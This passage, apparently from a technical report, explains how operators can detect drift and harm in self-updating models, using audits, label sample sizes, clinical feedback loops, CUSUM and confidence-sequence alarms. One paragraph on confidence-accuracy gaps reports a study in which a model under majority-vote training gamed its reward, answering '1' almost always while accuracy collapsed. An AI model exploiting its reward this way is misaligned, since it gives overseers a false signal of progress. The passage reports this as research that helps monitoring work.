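After five generations the two runs looked alike, and the one that later deteriorated had the slightly better figure. In that run, the measure also recovered sharply at generations 16 and 35 without any fresh data, so an operator who cancelled an alarm at the first improvement would have been wrong both times. In the restarted run, the measure fluctuated by tens of points after generation 5 with no clear trend, so a threshold has to allow for at least that much noise. Gu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate.

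Distinct-2 fell from 0.73 to 0.33 in the restarted run and from 0.72 to 0.25 in the other, which makes the runs look fairly similar. The effective number of word sequences separates them better. It fell from about 10,000 in both runs to about 75 in the restarted run and 10 in the other.

The paper also proposes a second, more cautious measure that allows for outputs left out of the calculation. It is a poor warning sign, because in the run with weights carried forward it stayed near zero until generation 19, when it rose by 1,921 just before the main measure fell sharply. Gu and colleagues suggest that a few dominant templates inflated it. But under their formula, a rise that large requires either more than 50,000 outputs or a round in which none were left out, so a change in the number of outputs may be a better explanation.

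### How many outputs it takes

To have a 95% chance of seeing a particular 1-in-1,000 output at least once, the operator needs to sample about 3,000 outputs. This is the n at which the chance of missing it, 0.999^n, falls to 5%. If the output does not appear in a sample of that size, it has probably become rarer.

Detecting that a rare output's rate has halved takes a large sample. Suppose the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per test and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. A one-sided test then needs about 20,000 outputs. The operator would expect 20 occurrences at the original rate and raise an alarm at 12 or fewer. This rule gives a false alarm in 3.9% of tests when the rate hasn't changed and detects a halving in 79%.

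This calculation applies when the operator knows the original rate exactly. If the operator has to estimate it from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample needs about 37,000 outputs. A system that produces 1,000 outputs a week would take 20 weeks to reach even the smaller sample size. If it retrained every week, the sample would mix outputs from 20 versions of the model.

Giving the model inputs that call for the rare output is much more efficient. Suppose a model recognises a rare kind of fraud 90% of the time, and drift halves this to 45%. With seven independent examples of that fraud, an alarm set to fire at four or fewer correct answers would detect the change 85% of the time and fire falsely in 2.6% of tests. The fixed probe set should therefore contain enough examples of each rare kind to report its results separately.

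For a language model, held-out human text can serve a similar purpose. The operator records the model's prediction error on rare and frequent words separately, as Le did, and watches whether the gap grows. This way, the operator doesn't have to wait for the model to produce the rare words itself.

A fixed probe set covers only the rare cases someone thought to include, so the broader measures remain useful for the others. The set's reference answers can also become outdated. Le trained models on invented facts about where 2,000 people lived, and changed 40% of the facts between rounds. With 30% fresh text and weights carried forward, the model named a former city for 21% of the people. A probe set that never changed could mark some of these answers as correct. The operator needs to check periodically that the reference answers are still true, and keep retired questions in a separate set so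 that the old figures stay comparable.

### Diversity in what users write

An assistant might also narrow what its users write, and those messages can become training data. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in WildChat, a dataset of conversations from one year on a website that gave access to ChatGPT models. It contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. The researchers removed 97,809 that looked like automated use.

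They used a language model to extract concepts from the conversations and arranged these in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, they take pairs of concepts and find the smallest branch containing both. If T is the size of the tree and B the size of that branch, diversity is

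1 − log(average of T/B) / log T.

The diversity score is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it is 0.5 if the smallest shared branch always contains 1,000 concepts.

The average in this formula gives repetition a lot of weight. If 99% of pairs are unrelated but 1% are identical, diversity in the same tree falls from 1 to 0.33. A single concept that makes up a tenth of all mentions is enough to cause this drop. The measure therefore detects a popular theme well, but it could stay almost unchanged if many rare concepts disappeared.

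Qiu and colleagues examined the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They fitted separate curves to diversity before and after each switch and tested whether the slope changed abruptly at the switch. Gradual influences, such as growing familiarity with chatbots, should not cause an abrupt change.

The trend on the main measure turned downwards at all three switches, and each change was statistically significant. Other measures gave less consistent results, especially at the last switch, where one turned upwards, though not significantly. Over the long term, diversity on these topics fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5.

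The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually, with controls for time, language and other factors. All six versions of this analysis linked updates to lower diversity, but the link was statistically significant in only two. It was not significant for the main measure (p = 0.07).

There are several other possible explanations. News events or the start of a school term could coincide with a switch. Users may have moved some tasks from one model to another, and people who found the assistant less useful may have left. A new version could also change what people ask because it has different abilities, whether or not its training data included earlier users' messages. Qiu and colleagues could not observe that training data, so they did not test the complete loop from users to model and back. They call their results early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why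 diversity fell.

A company that runs its own assistant could test this much more directly by giving the new version to a random half of its users and leaving the rest on the old one for a few weeks. News and school terms would then affect both groups equally, so a difference in the diversity of their messages would come from the update. To find out whether learning from users caused the difference, the company would also need a version trained the same way but without users' recent messages.

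## Checking against fresh labels

A labelled audit measures a model's error directly by comparing a sample of live outputs with correct answers obtained independently of the model. Entropy, output shares and counts of rare answers can all change without the model's answers getting worse, or hold steady while they do. The audit is therefore the reference for every other signal. Without one, an operator cannot tell whether an alarm was false or whether errors increased without triggering an alarm.

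### Running the audit

The operator should draw audit items at random from all live traffic. Complaints and user ratings can't replace this sample, because a fraud filter that stops flagging one kind of fraud may get few complaints about it. For each item, the operator should store the model's original output and version, since a later version may produce a different output.

Labellers should not see the model's output. Suppose the true error is 12%, and labellers who see the model's answers accept a third of its mistakes. The measured error is then 8%, and it falls further as the labellers come to trust the model. Labellers also make mistakes. If they mislabel 2% of items in a two-label task, a model with a true error of 10% appears to have an error of 11.6%. A constant mistake rate mostly shifts the baseline, but new staff or new instructions can change the rate in a way that looks like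 drift, so it helps to relabel some old items from time to time.

Audit items and near-copies of them must stay out of training, or the model will do better on them than on other traffic. But training on fresh human labels also limits the growth of bias. To use fresh labels for both purposes, an operator can randomly assign each item to the audit or to training before anyone labels it.

A random sample may not provide the best labels for training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares ways of choosing which wrong majority-vote labels to correct on a limited budget. The best method chose items where the correction would change the training signal most, which requires knowing the correct answers in advance. Training still collapsed with the other methods, including random choice.

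Audits also need a fixed schedule, because an operator who audits only after an alarm will find false alarms but not harm that set off no alarm.

### How many labels it takes

Suppose the error at release is 10% and the operator wants to detect a rise to 13%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test and an 80% chance of detection. The number of labels needed is

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

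where p₀ is 0.10 and p₁ is 0.13. This gives about 670 labels, or nearly seven weeks at 100 a week. The operator would expect 67 errors at the original rate and raise an alarm at about 80.

| Error rises from 10% to | Labels needed | Weeks at 100 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 5,730 | 57 |
| 12% | 1,470 | 15 |
| 13% | 670 | 6.7 |
| 15% | 250 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 69 | 0.7 |

These figures treat the original 10% as exact. If the 10% is an estimate from an earlier audit, detecting a rise to 13% takes about 1,400 labels in each audit. A model that retrains weekly goes through about seven versions while the operator collects 670 labels, and if harm begins halfway through, the labels from earlier weeks make the rise look smaller. Checking the total every week would raise the false-alarm rate above 5%, unless the operator uses a test that allows continuous checking.

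### Choosing which outputs to label

An audit needs fewer labels if the operator knows where errors are likely. Suppose the model is confident about 80% of messages and wrong on 4% of them, and uncertain about the other 20% and wrong on 34%. The overall error is 10%. In stratified sampling, the operator labels a set number of messages from each group, measures each group's error and weights it by the group's share of traffic. If the labels are split in proportion to traffic, about 560 give the same precision as 670 random ones. With the best split, which puts 38% of the labels in the uncertain group, about 470 are enough.

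Uncertainty-weighted sampling is more likely to select items the model is less sure about. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) shows how to do this and still get valid confidence intervals. But the method is risky when drift makes a model overconfident. Suppose the model in the example reports 99.5% confidence on the first group and 70% on the second, and the operator samples in proportion to the remaining uncertainty (0.5% and 30%). Only 42 of 670 labels then go to the first group, which makes up 80% of traffic. The estimated error is typically off by 2.5 points, no better than with 150 random labels.

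*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) solves this by mixing uncertainty-weighted and uniform sampling. In the example, choosing half the labels each way gives the precision of about 830 random labels. The method sets the mix from an early batch of labels and allows for mistakes in the estimated errors. In tests on survey data, census data and texts that GPT-4o had annotated, often with too much confidence, it was essentially never worse than uniform sampling, although the mathematical guarantee applies only to large samples.

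Comparing the live model with a frozen copy reduces the number of labels needed much further if the operator only wants to know whether updates have made the model worse. When the two models give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so a label doesn't help compare them. Suppose they disagree on 5% of messages in a two-label task, and the live model is wrong in four out of five disagreements, making its error rate 3 percentage points higher than the copy's. The operator can label 18 randomly chosen disagreements and raise an alarm if the live model is wrong in at least 13. This test detects the decline 87% of the time, with a 4.8% chance of a false alarm if the two models are equally accurate. The full audit is still necessary because this test cannot reveal errors that both models make, such as missing a new kind of fraud.

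### Adding cheap scores to a few labels

Prediction-powered estimation combines a small labelled sample with automated scores for a much larger one, such as a second model's judgments of whether each output is wrong. Suppose this scorer checks 10,000 outputs and flags 8% of them. People and the scorer then both check another 200 outputs. People find 24 errors, or 12%, while the scorer flags 18, or 9%. The scorer's figure is 3 points too low on this sample, so adding 3 points to the 8% gives an estimate of 11%. The labels alone would have given 12%, but these 200 outputs were probably slightly harder than usual, since the scorer flagged 9% of them compared with 8% of the larger sample.

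The estimate's precision depends on how often the scorer is right about individual outputs. If 15 of its 18 flags are real errors, the estimate is typically off by 1.7 points, compared with 2.3 for the labels alone. The 200 labels with the scorer are then as precise as about 350 labels without it. Giving the scorer a weight of 0.77 instead of 1 raises that number to about 375 and changes the estimate to 11.2%.

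There is a limit to the saving, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove for right-or-wrong scores. If ρ is the correlation between the cheap scores and the true ones, labels can become at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as valuable, however many outputs the scorer checks. In the example ρ is 0.69 and the limit is 1.9. If the scorer is no more accurate at judging answers than the model is at producing them, the limit is 2. In the researchers' experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A high rate of agreement with people is a poor guide to the saving. A scorer that never flagged anything would agree with them on 88% of the outputs in the example but save no labels.

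### A monitor that uses both

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas with such scores. In the main experiments, the monitor receives one labelled and 15 unlabelled outputs at each step. It estimates the average error since monitoring began and subtracts a margin for chance. It raises an alarm when the result exceeds a cautious estimate of the original error by more than the tolerated rise.

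The monitor keeps the original method's limit on the probability of any false alarm, even if the scorer is poor. The researchers usually set this limit at 25%, which may be too high for a team that has to investigate every alarm.

The first test used an image classifier on increasingly noisy pictures. The classifier's average error passed the limit at step 600, and a monitor that used only the labels raised an alarm at about step 800. With scores from a larger classifier, the alarm came at about step 760. A method without any labels raised no alarm during the test. In a version that measured squared error, using the classifier's own confidence as the score moved the alarm from about step 790 to about step 760.

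The researchers also monitored a language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. The average error passed the limit at step 280, and using the scores moved the alarm from about step 530 to about step 500. The scores shortened the detection delay by 12% here and by 20% in the first image test, or by 30 to 40 labels. The alarm came earlier with better scorers, at about step 509 with the weakest of five and at about step 450 with GPT-4.1.

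These gains are modest partly because the correction widens the range of possible scores. A single error score lies between 0 and 1, but at full weight the corrected score can lie between −1 and 2, which requires a larger margin. Zhang and colleagues show that the alarm comes earlier only if the reduction in noise outweighs the effect of this larger margin.

The average error since the start also reacts slowly after a long good period. If the error is 5% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 20%, the average takes 25 weeks to reach 10%.

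### When the scorer drifts

The estimate stays right on average even if the scorer drifts, as long as the operator remeasures the correction each period with the same version of the scorer. Suppose the scorer in the earlier example later flags only 3% of outputs, although the true error has risen to 16%. Fresh labels would show a 13-point shortfall, and adding it would bring the estimate to the correct 16%. With the old 3-point correction, the estimate would be 6%, and the error would seem to have nearly halved.

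The saving in labels is less dependable. If the scores come from the deployed model's own confidence and the model becomes 99% sure of everything, the scores hardly vary and the operator can't use them to identify wrong answers. The operator then needs as many labels as without the scores, just when the drift is most advanced. A useless scorer can even make the estimate less precise. If it flags a random 10% of outputs and the true error rate is also 10%, giving it full weight doubles the variance, so 200 labels give only the precision of 100.

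To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues adjust the scorer's weight using the previous 60 steps. With an inaccurate scorer, this version did about as well as using labels alone, whereas a fixed weight could do worse. But only the inputs changed in these experiments, not the models.

For a system that updates itself, a frozen copy or a separately trained model is a safer scorer than the live model. The copy may share some of the live model's errors, which reduces the saving but does not bias the estimate. Shafayat and colleagues similarly found that training was much more stable, and performed about as well, when the majority-vote labels came from the original model instead of the current one.

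### Labels that the model has changed

Some operators wait for real outcomes instead of paying for labels, but the model may have influenced those outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors treat the patients it flags, and some never develop low blood pressure, so the model seems to have overestimated their risk.

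Suppose such a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 60 of those 100 and 20 of the others would deteriorate. The model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who would deteriorate, is 60%, and its sensitivity is 60/80, or 75%. If treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 60, the predictive value calculated from the records falls to 30% and the sensitivity to 30/50, or 60%, even though the model is as good as before. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which this effect distorted sensitivity by about 40% and positive predictive value by about 65% when alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points.

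The opposite error, in which a harmful model looks accurate, is more dangerous. If doctors withhold an effective treatment from patients a model predicts will do badly, those patients do badly and the predictions appear correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows when a model can harm patients in this way and still be good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment. It also finds that getting worse at this may be a sign that the model is helping patients.

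Retraining on such outcomes can damage a good model. In the sepsis example, a retrained model would put the flagged patients' risk at 30%. If alerts require a risk of 50%, the alerts would stop, the treatment they prompt would stop too, and 60 patients would deteriorate again. The next retraining would bring the alerts back. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists this kind of oscillation among the risks of models that influence their own data.

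In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the problem with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. They retrained a mortality model once on outcomes that its own warnings had altered. With sensitivity held at 90%, its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell by between 9% and 39%, depending on how often doctors followed the warnings and how well treatment worked. Someone else's model can also alter an operator's labels. When the researchers trained a new mortality model after a kidney-injury model had been in use, specificity fell by between 8% and 15%.

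Retraining can still help when a model's predictions don't affect the outcomes. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated updates on past records, where the predictions could not influence admissions. Without updates, the probability that the model ranked a patient who was admitted above one who was not fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while weekly retraining kept it at 0.838.

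Once a model is in use, outcomes unaffected by its predictions become scarce. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* mentions this difficulty for SPARRA, a Scottish model. When its developers were preparing version 4, family doctors could already see and act on version 3's scores. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record when a model is used, and Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends tracking every patient affected by predictions. Without such a record, nobody can later tell which outcomes the predictions changed.

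### What to monitor when alerts change treatment

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares three criteria for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors see the prediction and decide whether to schedule an early follow-up appointment.

| Criterion | When it is violated | Advantage | Drawback |
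|---|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Too few positive or negative predictions are correct | Easy to interpret | Can miss harm in a subgroup |
| Predictive values by subgroup | The same, within a chosen group of patients | Can detect local harm | Needs more data beforehand and a correction for multiple tests |
| No overconfident risks | Predicted risks are more extreme than the real rates in some group | Sensitive to small changes | Harder to interpret, and may react to a minor or old fault |

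The first two criteria require weighting. If only one in ten similar patients went without follow-up, that patient has to count for ten when the operator estimates outcomes without follow-up. If every such patient received follow-up, the operator has no outcomes to weight. The third criterion avoids these weights by comparing each patient's outcome with the risk predicted under the treatment that patient received. With ordinary records, all three criteria assume that the data include everything that affects both the treatment decision and the outcome. Randomising treatment removes the need for this assumption.

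The researchers simulated 12 kinds of sudden deterioration. A simple monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest when all patients were affected but among the slowest in some other cases. It was fast partly because the measured predictive value had already dropped when the model went into use. Of the methods that allowed for treatment, the third criterion consistently detected the most, and its lead tended to be larger when the deterioration was small or affected few patients. Randomised treatment helped only in some cases, and the researchers concluded that using the third criterion with ordinary records was a reasonable choice for this model.

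*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that uses only patients who received standard care. It compares outcomes among patients with similar predicted risks. If 30% of the standard-care patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome, the prediction is sound whether there are 80 such patients or 10. The method is valid if treatment decisions are unrelated to the outcome after accounting for known factors, or if the bias from any remaining relationship stays constant.

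High trust in the model generally delayed detection in their simulations, because few high-risk patients remained untreated. Retraining corrected the model quickly after a small shift, which delayed the alarm, but it was too slow to make much difference after a large one. On records of nausea after surgery, the method raised an alarm for a model that was never updated but not for one that was continually retrained. However, the monitoring periods began ten months apart, so retraining may not fully explain the difference.

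Ansari and colleagues object that both methods test for a change without measuring its size. They propose adding back the cases that alerts prevented:

true predictive value = observed predictive value + prevented cases / flagged patients.

In the sepsis example this gives 30% + 30/100 = 60%. The number of prevented cases is calculated from the rise in treatment and an estimate of how much treatment lowers the risk. If the operator thinks treatment lowers the risk by 20 points when it really lowers it by 30, the corrected figure is 50%. Corrected figures were close to the true ones in simulations, but with real records nobody can fully verify the estimated effect.

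Withholding the model's output from randomly chosen patients would be a direct test, though Ansari and colleagues warn that it could put those patients at risk. Random exceptions are more practical where mistakes do less harm. For example, a lender could approve a small random share of the applicants its model would reject and see how many repay.

### The gap between confidence and accuracy

An audit also makes the unlabelled signals more informative. The confidence–accuracy gap is the model's average confidence in its answers minus its audited accuracy over the same period. The warning sign is confidence that rises while accuracy stays flat or falls. In the first run of the toy loop, where the model trains only on its own labels, the gap shows a problem that accuracy alone does not.

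| Round | Average confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 72.1 | 53.3 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 54.6 | 37.9 |
| 5 | 99.7 | 55.0 | 44.7 |

Accuracy improves in every round, but confidence rises much faster. In the second run, where half the labels are fresh, the gap between them settles at about 5.5 points. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 500 audit labels under the same 5% and 80% conditions as before.

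When a language model answers each question several times, agreement between its attempts can take the place of confidence. He et al. apply the same idea to training, treating a divergence between the majority-vote reward and the reward for correct answers as a sign that the model is exploiting its reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* reports an extreme case, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 during majority-vote training while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The model had come to answer "1" almost every time, which is correct for about 2.4% of the problems.

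The gap grows because majority-vote training strengthens the most common answer whether or not it is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so an audit of easy questions could miss the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a small model on competition problems where its majority answers were nearly always wrong. The share of attempts that gave the most common answer approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero. Sampling more attempts reduces noise in the vote but cannot correct a wrong majority.

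A wider gap can have causes other than drift. Unfamiliar inputs may lower accuracy without lowering confidence, so the operator should run the frozen copy on the same audit items. If the frozen copy's gap widens by the same amount, the inputs are the more likely cause. A change in sampling temperature can also alter the measured confidence. An average gap of zero may hide overconfidence on fraud and underconfidence on ordinary mail, so the operator should also calculate the gap separately for each group with enough labels.

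The gap between confidence and accuracy can't replace the error rate. If both fall from 90% to 70%, the gap stays at zero even though the error rate has tripled.

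## Turning a measurement into an alarm

Every signal varies by chance, so the operator needs a rule for deciding when a reading is unusual enough to act on. False alarms are frequent if the operator runs a standard test every day and raises an alarm whenever the result would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. On independent data, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

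Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest day's, doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated an operator who recalculates an ordinary 90% lower bound on an average as new results arrive. At any time chosen in advance, the bound was wrong in about 10% of runs, as intended. But the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%.

The operator can divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among the tests. With daily tests over 30 days, each test gets 0.17% and needs 2.3 times as many labels to detect the same change just as reliably. Over a year, it needs 3.2 times as many. If the monitoring has no end date, the test on day t can get a share of 6/(π²t²) of the 5%, since these shares never add up to more than 1. Day 1 then gets 3% and day 30 only 0.003%. Dividing the 5% makes the tests stricter than necessary if they reuse the same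 data, because their false alarms overlap. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation, a method designed for continuous checking gave tighter bounds at every sample size.

### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

A confidence sequence gives a range after each observation, with a stated probability, such as 95%, that every range contains the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has that probability only at one time chosen in advance. The ranges in a confidence sequence are wider, but the probability holds however often the operator checks them. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method raises an alarm when the lower end of the range for the live error exceeds the tolerated rise plus an upper bound on the original error. A false alarm is possible only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, so its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities that each is wrong.

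Betting tests, such as the one on entropy, give the same kind of guarantee. Suppose a model's error rate was 10% at release, and the operator accepts up to 15% and wants to detect a rise to 30%. The imaginary money starts at one unit. Each wrong answer in the audit multiplies it by 0.30/0.15, or 2, and each right answer by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. As long as the error rate is at most 15%, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. At an error rate of 30%, it typically reaches 20 units after about 42 labels.

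That figure assumes the harm is there from the start. While the model is healthy, with an error of 10%, the money shrinks by about a tenth per label. After 1,000 healthy labels, the test would need about 1,500 labels at an error of 30% to recover the losses and reach 20 units. Betting less while the error is low, as the betting test on entropy does when it detects no change, reduces the losses, but continually starting new bets is more effective.

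### Limiting how often false alarms come

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, prevents such losses from building up. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write it as a bet that returns to its starting stake whenever it falls below it:

M_new = factor × max(M_old, 1).

It is easier to follow in logarithms. With base 2, a wrong answer adds 1 to the sum and a right answer subtracts 0.28. If the operator labels 20 outputs a day and k of them are wrong, the day's update is

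S_new = max(0, S_old + 1.28k − 5.6).

False alarms are usually measured here by the average run length, the average time to the first alarm if no harm ever occurs. In days, this is at least as large as the threshold for M. An alarm at S = 10, where M is 1,024, therefore has an average run length of at least 1,024 days, or 2.8 years.

In the run below, the true error is 10% up to day 5 and 30% from day 6.

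| Day | Wrong answers out of 20 | Change before the floor at zero | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −4.32 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | +0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | −3.04 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | −1.76 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | +2.08 | 2.08 |
| 7 | 4 | −0.48 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 8 | +4.64 | 6.24 |
| 9 | 5 | +0.80 | 7.04 |
| 10 | 7 | +3.36 | 10.40 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the end of the fifth harmful day. A daily test that fires at five or more wrong answers would have given a false alarm on day 3. When the error rate is 10%, the chance of five or more wrong answers in a day is 4.3%.

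At an error of 30%, the sum rises by 2.08 a day on average, so it takes about 4.8 days to reach 10. Doubling the average time between false alarms requires raising the threshold by only 1, which adds half a day to the detection delay. Multiplying it by ten, to 28 years, adds 1.6 days. The delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. Shin and colleagues point out that if the operator knows how the data behave before and after the change, no other method with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay.

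Usually the operator doesn't know how large the harm will be. If the error rises only to 20%, the sum in the example falls by 0.48 on an average day, so the alarm may take a very long time even though the error is above the limit. A sum designed for a 20% error would detect that rise in about 38 days. Shin and colleagues show that the operator can run several versions of the sum and average their M values without losing the guarantee. Averaging these two versions would delay detection of a 30% error by about half a day and of a 20% error by about four days.

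Their main example is the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They assumed only that each game's score difference was between −80 and 80 points, and looked for a rise in the average from −1 or below to above 1. They set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons, and the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, the first after the star player LeBron James returned.

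A detector with an average run length of 1,024 days can raise a false alarm much sooner. If false alarms come at a constant rate, there is a 30% chance of one in the first year, and an operator with 50 such deployments would see one about every 20 days. The chance of an early false alarm can also differ between methods with similar average run lengths. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, compared several methods with average run lengths of about 1,000 steps. Their chance of a false alarm in the first 100 steps ranged from 2.6% to 9.2%.

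### Choosing between the guarantees

Confidence sequences can also limit how often false alarms occur. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, start a new sequence at every observation and raise an alarm when no single value lies in all the sequences' ranges. If each sequence has an error probability of α, the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least 1/α. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to harmful shifts and finds that the method detects larger increases in error sooner.

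The operator can instead limit the chance of any false alarm by giving each later sequence a smaller share of the error probability. Shekhar and Ramdas note that the delay then generally grows with the logarithm of the time of the change, so it has no upper limit. Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe the equivalent for bets, in which the bet that starts on day j gets 1/(j(j + 1)) of the initial money. The table shows the approximate delay in days for the audit example, with an error of 30% after the change.

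| Method | Guarantee | Delay after 10 healthy days | Delay after 1,000 healthy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet with fixed stakes | At most a 5% chance of any false alarm | 17 | 1,460 |
| A new bet every day, with shrinking shares | At most a 5% chance of any false alarm | 5.5 | 12 |
| Cumulative sum | At least 1,024 days to a false alarm, on average | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Dandapanthula and Ramdas stress that a detector with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm on a healthy system, however long that average is. The cumulative sum therefore suits alarms that lead to a check that takes little effort, such as an extra labelled audit. If the alarm automatically takes a product offline, it may be better to limit the chance of any false alarm, even if real drift then takes longer to detect.

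### A monitor for classifiers that adapt

These methods need a stream of labels, which a classifier that adapts to unlabelled inputs usually lacks. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor to such classifiers. It tests the hypothesis that the average error since deployment never exceeds the original model's error on the original data by more than a set tolerance. Because the model keeps changing, the average uses the error each batch received from the version of the model that handled it.

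The monitor uses the model's uncertainty in place of labels, defined as 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the most likely category. It flags every input whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The uncertainty has to be higher for most wrong answers than for most right ones, but it doesn't have to be an accurate estimate of the chance of error.

Adaptation can change the scale of the model's uncertainty. *Tent*, for example, trains the model to be more confident, so a fixed threshold might soon flag nothing. So after every update, the monitor runs the new model on a stored set of labelled items from the original data and picks the threshold with the best F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and flags on correct answers.

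It then calculates a lower bound on the error:

average live error ≥ average share of live inputs flagged − share of original items flagged although correct.

Suppose the original model flagged 5% of the original items despite answering them correctly, and the monitor has since flagged 30% of live inputs. The bound is the difference, 25 percentage points. To allow for chance, the monitor uses a confidence sequence for the share of live inputs flagged and a margin for the share of original items flagged.

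The bound holds only if the share of live inputs flagged although correct is no greater than the same share on the original data plus the share of live errors that the monitor misses. The table shows two ways the 30% could arise.

| Share of live inputs | Assumption holds | Assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and wrong | 22% | 15% |
| Flagged although correct | 8% | 15% |
| Wrong but not flagged | 6% | 3% |
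| True error | 28% | 18% |
| Calculated lower bound | 25% | 25% |

In the second case, the model has become unsure about inputs it still gets right, and the monitor could raise a false alarm. A model that is confident and wrong does not violate the assumption, but it makes the bound too low, so the monitor may fail to raise an alarm when it should. An operator can check the assumption only with live labels.

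In most tests, Schirmer and colleagues tolerated a rise in error of 5 percentage points and allowed a total false-alarm probability of 0.2. They used 1,000 labelled original items. At this sample size, the formula in their paper adds a margin of about 6 points for the original error, so the live bound must rise about 11 points above the measured original error to trigger an alarm.

The alarm monitored classifiers that used *Tent* and three other adaptation methods. It stayed silent on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It also stayed silent on satellite images taken in later years than the training data, where the error rose steadily but remained within the limit. Under the most severe noise, it fired within 25 steps, or 800 images, for every adaptation method. It also detected the harmful shift when models trained on earlier American school portraits classified portraits from 1970 to 2013. When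 noise increased gradually, it fired only slightly later than an alarm with access to all the labels.

A simpler monitor that treated average uncertainty as if it were the error rate detected the harm in only one case in the gradual test. It also gave a false alarm on ordinary photographs with one adaptation method. The assumption generally held after a short initial period. The only lasting violation occurred with a model that did not adapt.

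In another test, the researchers made *Tent* collapse by setting a very high learning rate. They raised the tolerance to 20 points so that the mild noise in the images alone would not set off the alarm. Within a few steps the model assigned every image to the same category, and the alarm fired shortly afterwards. The labelled items probably made the collapse detectable. A model that always gives one answer is wrong on almost all of them, so the best threshold flags nearly everything. An operator with labelled items can also detect this kind of collapse just by measuring the updated model's error on them.

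The alarm failed under severe noise for two methods that adapt only the model's last layer. Schirmer and colleagues attribute this to a rescaling step in these methods that makes the uncertainty similar for all inputs. Replacing the uncertainty with the distance between an input's internal features and the nearest category's reference point gave a tighter bound. The operator therefore has to test the proxy with the update method they use.

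The two silent streams are encouraging, but they aren't enough to establish a false-alarm rate. Each test had 20 runs, which differed only in the order of the test images and the choice of labelled items. The tests also left out a sudden failure after a long healthy period, the case where the monitor's running average matters most.

### What a running average hides

Suppose the error is 10% for n batches and then jumps to 60%, and the limit is 15%. The average since deployment crosses the limit after

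n × (15 − 10)/(60 − 15) = n/9

further batches. That is about 111 batches if 1,000 healthy ones came before, and about 1,111 if 10,000 did. With 32 images per batch, the second model would give about 21,000 wrong answers before its average error even reached the limit. The alarm would come later still, because the lower bound lies below the average. If the error rose only to 20%, the average would need as many bad batches as there had been good ones.

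The false-alarm guarantee remains valid throughout, because harm is defined as the average since deployment crossing the limit. The monitor does not test whether the current version works well, so an operator cannot conclude that from the absence of an alarm.

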